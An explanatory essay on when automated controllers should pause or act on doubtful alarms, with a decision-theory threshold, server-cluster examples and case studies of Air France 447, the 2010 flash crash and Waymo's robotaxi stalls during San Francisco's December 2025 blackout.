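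A useful test on the 100 servers would cut off the controller's contact with 54, then 55, then all of them, since the Kubernetes rule changes at each step. It should also restore contact gradually, because the halt ends when the first server returns. In the three-zone cluster, this would show whether the controller starts evicting healthy work from the two zones still out of contact.

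## When stopping is worse than acting

A test that cuts healthy servers off from a controller can show whether its suspension rule works, but not whether it triggers at the right point. A controller that stops too late shuts down healthy servers, and one that stops too early leaves dead ones in place. To set the threshold, an operator has to judge how much harm each error would do.

### The decision rule

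Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm comes from a shared failure or an observation failure, so the fault is local with probability $1-q$. Let $B$ be the benefit of repairing a local fault now instead of after a person has looked at it, and let $H$ be the harm of making the same repair when the fault is not local. On average, repairing gains $(1-q)B$ and loses $qH$. If pausing costs nothing beyond the lost benefit, the controller should act when $(1-q)B > qH$, or

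$$q < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Only the ratio of $H$ to $B$ matters. If they are equal, the controller should act as long as $q$ is below 0.5. If a wrong repair does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, it should act only below 1/51, or about 0.02. The earlier odds for the 100 servers supply $q$:

| Silent servers | $q$ | $H$ equal to $B$ | $H$ fifty times $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 | Repair | Repair |
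| 3 | 0.007 | Repair | Repair |
| 4 | 0.22 | Repair | Pause |
| 5 | 0.94 | Pause | Pause |

The answer is not very sensitive to the ratio of $H$ to $B$. $H$ would have to be about 150 times $B$ to justify a pause at three silent servers, and less than 7% of $B$ to justify a repair at five.

A threshold of four would also cause this operator very few needless pauses. At the assumed failure rate, four or more servers fail separately on the same day about once in 750 years. On busy days, when each server is ten times as likely to fail, this would happen on about one such day in 54.

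### Why the default thresholds are higher

Kubernetes, Envoy and NVSentinel wait until about half the servers look unhealthy before stopping. With fifty silent servers, $q$ is practically 1, so only $H$ can justify carrying on.

The harm of a wrong repair depends on how many servers the controller removes. If it wrongly replaces four healthy servers out of the 100, the load on the others rises from 70% to about 73% until the replacements start, and the queueing model's average response time rises from 167 to about 185 milliseconds. Four dead servers left in place would have the same effect for as long as they stayed there. $H$ may be no larger than $B$ when the controller removes so few servers, but it is very large when the controller removes forty, because the remaining sixty cannot carry the traffic.

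Slow removal also lowers $H$. A controller that removes one server every 100 seconds takes half an hour to use up the website's 18 spares. If staff can step in within that time, a wrong decision does limited damage however many servers are silent. This justifies the slower removal Kubernetes uses above its 55% threshold, but not removal at the normal rate when forty servers are silent, because the controller then moves all their work before anyone is likely to have found the cause.

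A shared failure can also need a repair. If a rack loses power, its ten servers are really down, and their work should move elsewhere. Under the rule above, the controller would pause, because $q$ covers every cause that is not local. If the controller moves work rather than just replacing machines in place, the operator should count only the cases in which moving would be wrong. Suppose that when a whole rack falls silent, the cause is a power failure eight times out of ten and a broken monitoring link the other two. Moving the work is then a mistake with probability 0.2, so the controller should go ahead unless a wrong move does more than four times the harm that a right one prevents. A bad update would change the calculation, since the moved programs would carry the defect with them.

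A default percentage low enough to stop repairs when four of 100 servers fail would also stop them at the first failure in any cluster of 25 or fewer.

### Dead servers that stay on the list

Small clusters already run into this with the existing defaults, including the 85% rule in Eureka, Netflix's registry. Spyker (2013), in *Instances not being removed from Eureka*, reported that servers he had terminated stayed listed for hours instead of the 90 seconds he expected. His prototype had as few as two servers, so losing one halved the heartbeats. A Netflix engineer suggested that the rule was the cause, and the entries expired normally once Spyker turned it off.

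In 2015 a Stack Overflow user called restwzeasy described a more damaging case. A virtual machine had gone down unexpectedly, and more than 15 hours later Eureka still listed the dead servers, so other programs kept sending them requests and getting errors. The user had hoped Eureka would eventually adjust to the smaller number of servers, but another user replied that the threshold doesn't adapt and the suspension lasts until enough servers come back.

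These two complaints are more than a decade old, and neither shows how often the problem occurs. But the cause is clear enough. The rule starts a suspension when servers go missing, on the assumption that they will return. If they don't, the suspension continues because they are still missing.

NVSentinel has a similar weakness in clusters with one or two GPU nodes. Isolating the first node trips the breaker, and that node then stays out of use, even if it recovers, until someone returns it by hand. One temporary fault could therefore take half of a two-node cluster out of service.

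NVIDIA's instructions for that engineer include a precaution against an observation failure. Before returning a node to service, the engineer looks up its remaining faults. A failed lookup returns an empty list, the same result as for a healthy node. The recommended command therefore checks that the lookup succeeded before reporting that there are no faults.

A long suspension does much less harm to the 100 servers than to the two. The 100 servers lose one machine to a local fault about every ten days, so it would take about half a year to use up their 18 spares, while the two servers have no such margin.

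### When pausing has a price

In the cases so far, pausing did no harm when the alarm was shared or false. But some systems cannot stop without causing problems. An aircraft has to keep flying when its autopilot switches off, and a car that stops at a junction blocks the road.

Let $S$ be the harm that pausing does when the alarm is shared or false. The controller should then act when $(1-q)B - qH > -qS$. If $H$ is greater than $S$, this becomes

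$$q < \frac{B}{B+H-S}.$$

If $S$ is at least as large as $H$, the controller should always act. With four silent servers and $H$ at 50 times $B$, the controller paused. In that case, it should act instead if pausing does more than about 46 times as much harm as a correct repair does good.

$S$ is also hard for one controller to estimate because it can depend on how many others stop at the same time. A pause that does almost no harm alone may do a lot of harm when a whole fleet or market pauses at once.

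### Air France 447, June 2009

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controls engine thrust, and the pilots had to fly by hand.

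The A330 has three sources of airspeed data. Its autopilot computers compare each source with the other two and need at least two that they consider valid. The computers that run the flight controls normally use the middle value. They discard one source if it differs too much from the others. If the remaining two also disagree, they reject both and remove some of the automatic protections. They also remove these protections if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. On the captain's display, the speed dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

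Six months before flight 447, two frozen sensors on an aircraft near Perpignan gave matching readings, and its computers accepted them. On flight 447, the readings disagreed and the computers correctly rejected them. If the autopilot had kept using them, it might have reacted violently to a loss of speed that never happened.

But the handover left two surprised co-pilots flying at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence, without the protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds were consistent again. By then the stall warning was sounding continuously, and the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

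A second suspension made the situation harder to understand. To prevent false stall warnings, the computers are designed to treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, so the warning cannot sound. On flight 447 the angle exceeded 40 degrees, the speeds became invalid, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

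The crew had a fallback that needed no airspeed reading. Airbus's procedure for doubtful speeds tells pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits while they look up more precise values. All three pilots had practised with doubtful airspeed in a simulator the previous season, but they did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure. In 17 other cases that BEA compared in similar conditions, crews rarely called for the procedure, some found it hard to choose a procedure amid so many warnings, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the rest of what they saw.

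Those crews survived to describe what happened, so the handover does not usually end in disaster. Still, a suspension rule that relies on a person works only if that person recognises the situation within seconds. The fourth premise of the argument for stopping is that people can find the cause before things get much worse. That premise failed here, even though the false readings lasted only about a minute.

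### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading firms use automatic limits that stop their programs when prices move too fast or losses grow too large. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many of those limits took effect within minutes of each other. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported on their joint investigation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, gave his own account of how it reached its conclusions.

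At 2:32 p.m. a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, with no limit on price or time. Offers to buy had totalled about 100,000 contracts that morning, but only 15,000 remained at 2:40, and about 1,000 some four minutes later. The E-Mini and a large fund that tracks the same index fell by about 5% in five minutes.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safety system paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. According to the joint findings, selling pressure eased during the pause and buying interest increased. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

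Hundreds of individual shares and funds then collapsed. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later, then rose more than 25% in the next five minutes. Some securities traded for a penny or less. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

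Investigators interviewed the firms that had stopped trading. Berman reports that the firms could not tell whether prices were really moving so fast or something was wrong with their data. They could not trade safely on bad data, and many did not want to trade if the prices were real. Stopping was therefore reasonable for each firm, but together the firms removed the buyers that the market needed.

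The prices were mostly real. Some firms noticed delays in the public price feeds, but most of those that normally stood ready to trade took their data directly from the exchanges and told investigators that the delays weren't a serious problem. They had suspected bad data during a real event that was affecting the whole market.

Berman thought the firms' separate pauses were a large part of the trouble, because they began at different times and worked in different ways. Regulators first responded with a trial programme that paused trading in a share everywhere when its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. In its first few months the rule stopped trading in about a dozen shares, which Berman considered a success. Those pauses are reasonable evidence that the mechanism works, but none tested it against a market-wide crash. Berman also reported wide support for replacing the rule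 with limits that would prevent trades outside a price band but let trading continue inside it. He said these limits would treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But a car that is unsure may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and it waits until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog. The company said it had introduced these confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and that they had worked during smaller outages.

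Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to a regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the count includes some cars held up by ordinary traffic rather than dark lights.

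A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can jam. Suppose 500 cars are on the road, each car reaches a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving, and 40 remote workers each answer one request a minute.

| Share of crossings that need an answer | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 1 minute |
| 20% | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30% | 233 | 5.8 minutes |

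At 10%, the workers keep up. At 20%, the moving cars would generate 50 requests a minute, more than the workers can answer, so the queue grows until enough cars have stopped to bring requests down to 40. The model doesn't include cars stuck behind other cars, which would make the jam worse.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so the remote workers may have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that the industry handles excess requests badly and treats each car as independent when it is part of a larger system, but he calls this speculation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

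According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for all its cities. CBS reported that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention the loss of contact and attributes the problem to the volume of requests. The cause matters for the remedy because extra workers would not help cars that cannot reach them.

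The harm spread beyond Waymo's customers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another that was in their way as they drove to the burning substation that had caused the power failure. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for such problems, which was also overloaded, and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

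Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Some probably concerned cars that had stopped earlier, but a fleet also can't leave the streets as soon as a company stops taking bookings, because every car needs somewhere to park or a clear road to a depot.

### What Waymo and its regulators did next

Waymo says a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now alerts its staff so they can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there treat the dark lights as part of a wider event and send fewer requests. At the City Hall hearing, the company took full responsibility for city departments' difficulty reaching it. In its filing, though, it argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

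The city disagreed, and SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, tests of those plans with local agencies, and public data on where and how long cars stop. In Roy (2025), Koopman and another specialist, Missy Cummings, also called for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

Shortly after the outage, CBT News reported that the California Public Utilities Commission was reviewing it and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was writing rules on remote operations. DMV rules approved on 28 April 2026 let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). On 14 August the commission approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).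 The city has begun using virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events, and the mayor supports state and national standards for emergencies, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Partial suspension stops only the actions that the doubtful data affect, or reduces their number. Eureka does a little of this, because a server that shuts down properly can still remove itself from the list. Meta's FIRE platform goes further when it traces errors to one experiment and cancels only that experiment, though such cancellations were rare in the published sample. The best robotaxi example is in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, which reports that Waymo reduced its fleet before that day's storm and paused the service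 at about 11 a.m. Two cars still got stuck in San Francisco. With fewer cars on the road, fewer can block it, but one storm can't show how many would have stalled without the reduction.

A time limit would have helped the Eureka users, but it could also end a suspension that was justified. If Eureka removed silent servers after five minutes, as one user wanted, a six-minute network fault would empty its list of healthy servers. It would be safer to run another check when the limit expires, such as asking the programs that use a server whether it still answers.

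The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the strongest evidence for a time limit, since prices steadied as soon as it ended. But it is only one event, and the price might have recovered anyway. The pause also worked when buyers needed only a moment to return. On flight 447, the airspeed readings were consistent again after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was slow, close to its maximum height and giving a stall warning. Automatically switching the autopilot back on then might not have saved it.

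A safe default that needs no reply avoids both the queue and the wait. Flight 447 had one for its engines. When the automatic thrust control disconnected, the thrust stayed at its last value until the crew changed it. The procedure for nose angle and thrust was also a default, but the crew had to remember it. The evidence from the 17 other flights therefore supports building such a default into the machine, though it doesn't show that doing so would have prevented the accident.

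Waymo's four-way stop is also a safe default, but waiting in a junction is not. The first five hours of the outage are fairly good evidence for the four-way stop, although that evidence comes from the company's own account. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback should set a minimum standard, since a system that stops in a traffic lane does something a human driver would not. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed the regulations that require one.

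Telling every unit about the wider event changes $q$ itself. Suppose that one traffic light in 1,000 is dark on a normal day and that a car wrongly sees a working light as dark once in 1,000 times. When a light looks dark, the chance that it is really working is about one half. In a district where 90% of the lights are out, that chance falls to about one in 9,000. If wrongly treating a working light as dark does 100 times as much harm as a quick crossing does good, the threshold for crossing without confirmation is about one in 100. The car should therefore ask for confirmation on a normal day and cross without asking during the blackout.

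The common trading pause applies the same idea to firms, so that none has to guess whether the others have stopped. The evidence for it is real but limited to about a dozen pauses. The argument for Waymo's region marking is stronger, but the evidence is weaker because the company's filing includes no figures for how many requests the marking prevents.

A shared message can also be ignored or out of date. On the night of the outage, San Francisco twice warned driverless-car companies to avoid the area of a working fire, and a Waymo still blocked a fire crew. An outdated message may be more dangerous than an ignored one because it can be wrong for every car at once. If power returned to a district but the blackout mark stayed, a light that looked dark would again have an even chance of working, and every car there would cross without checking first.
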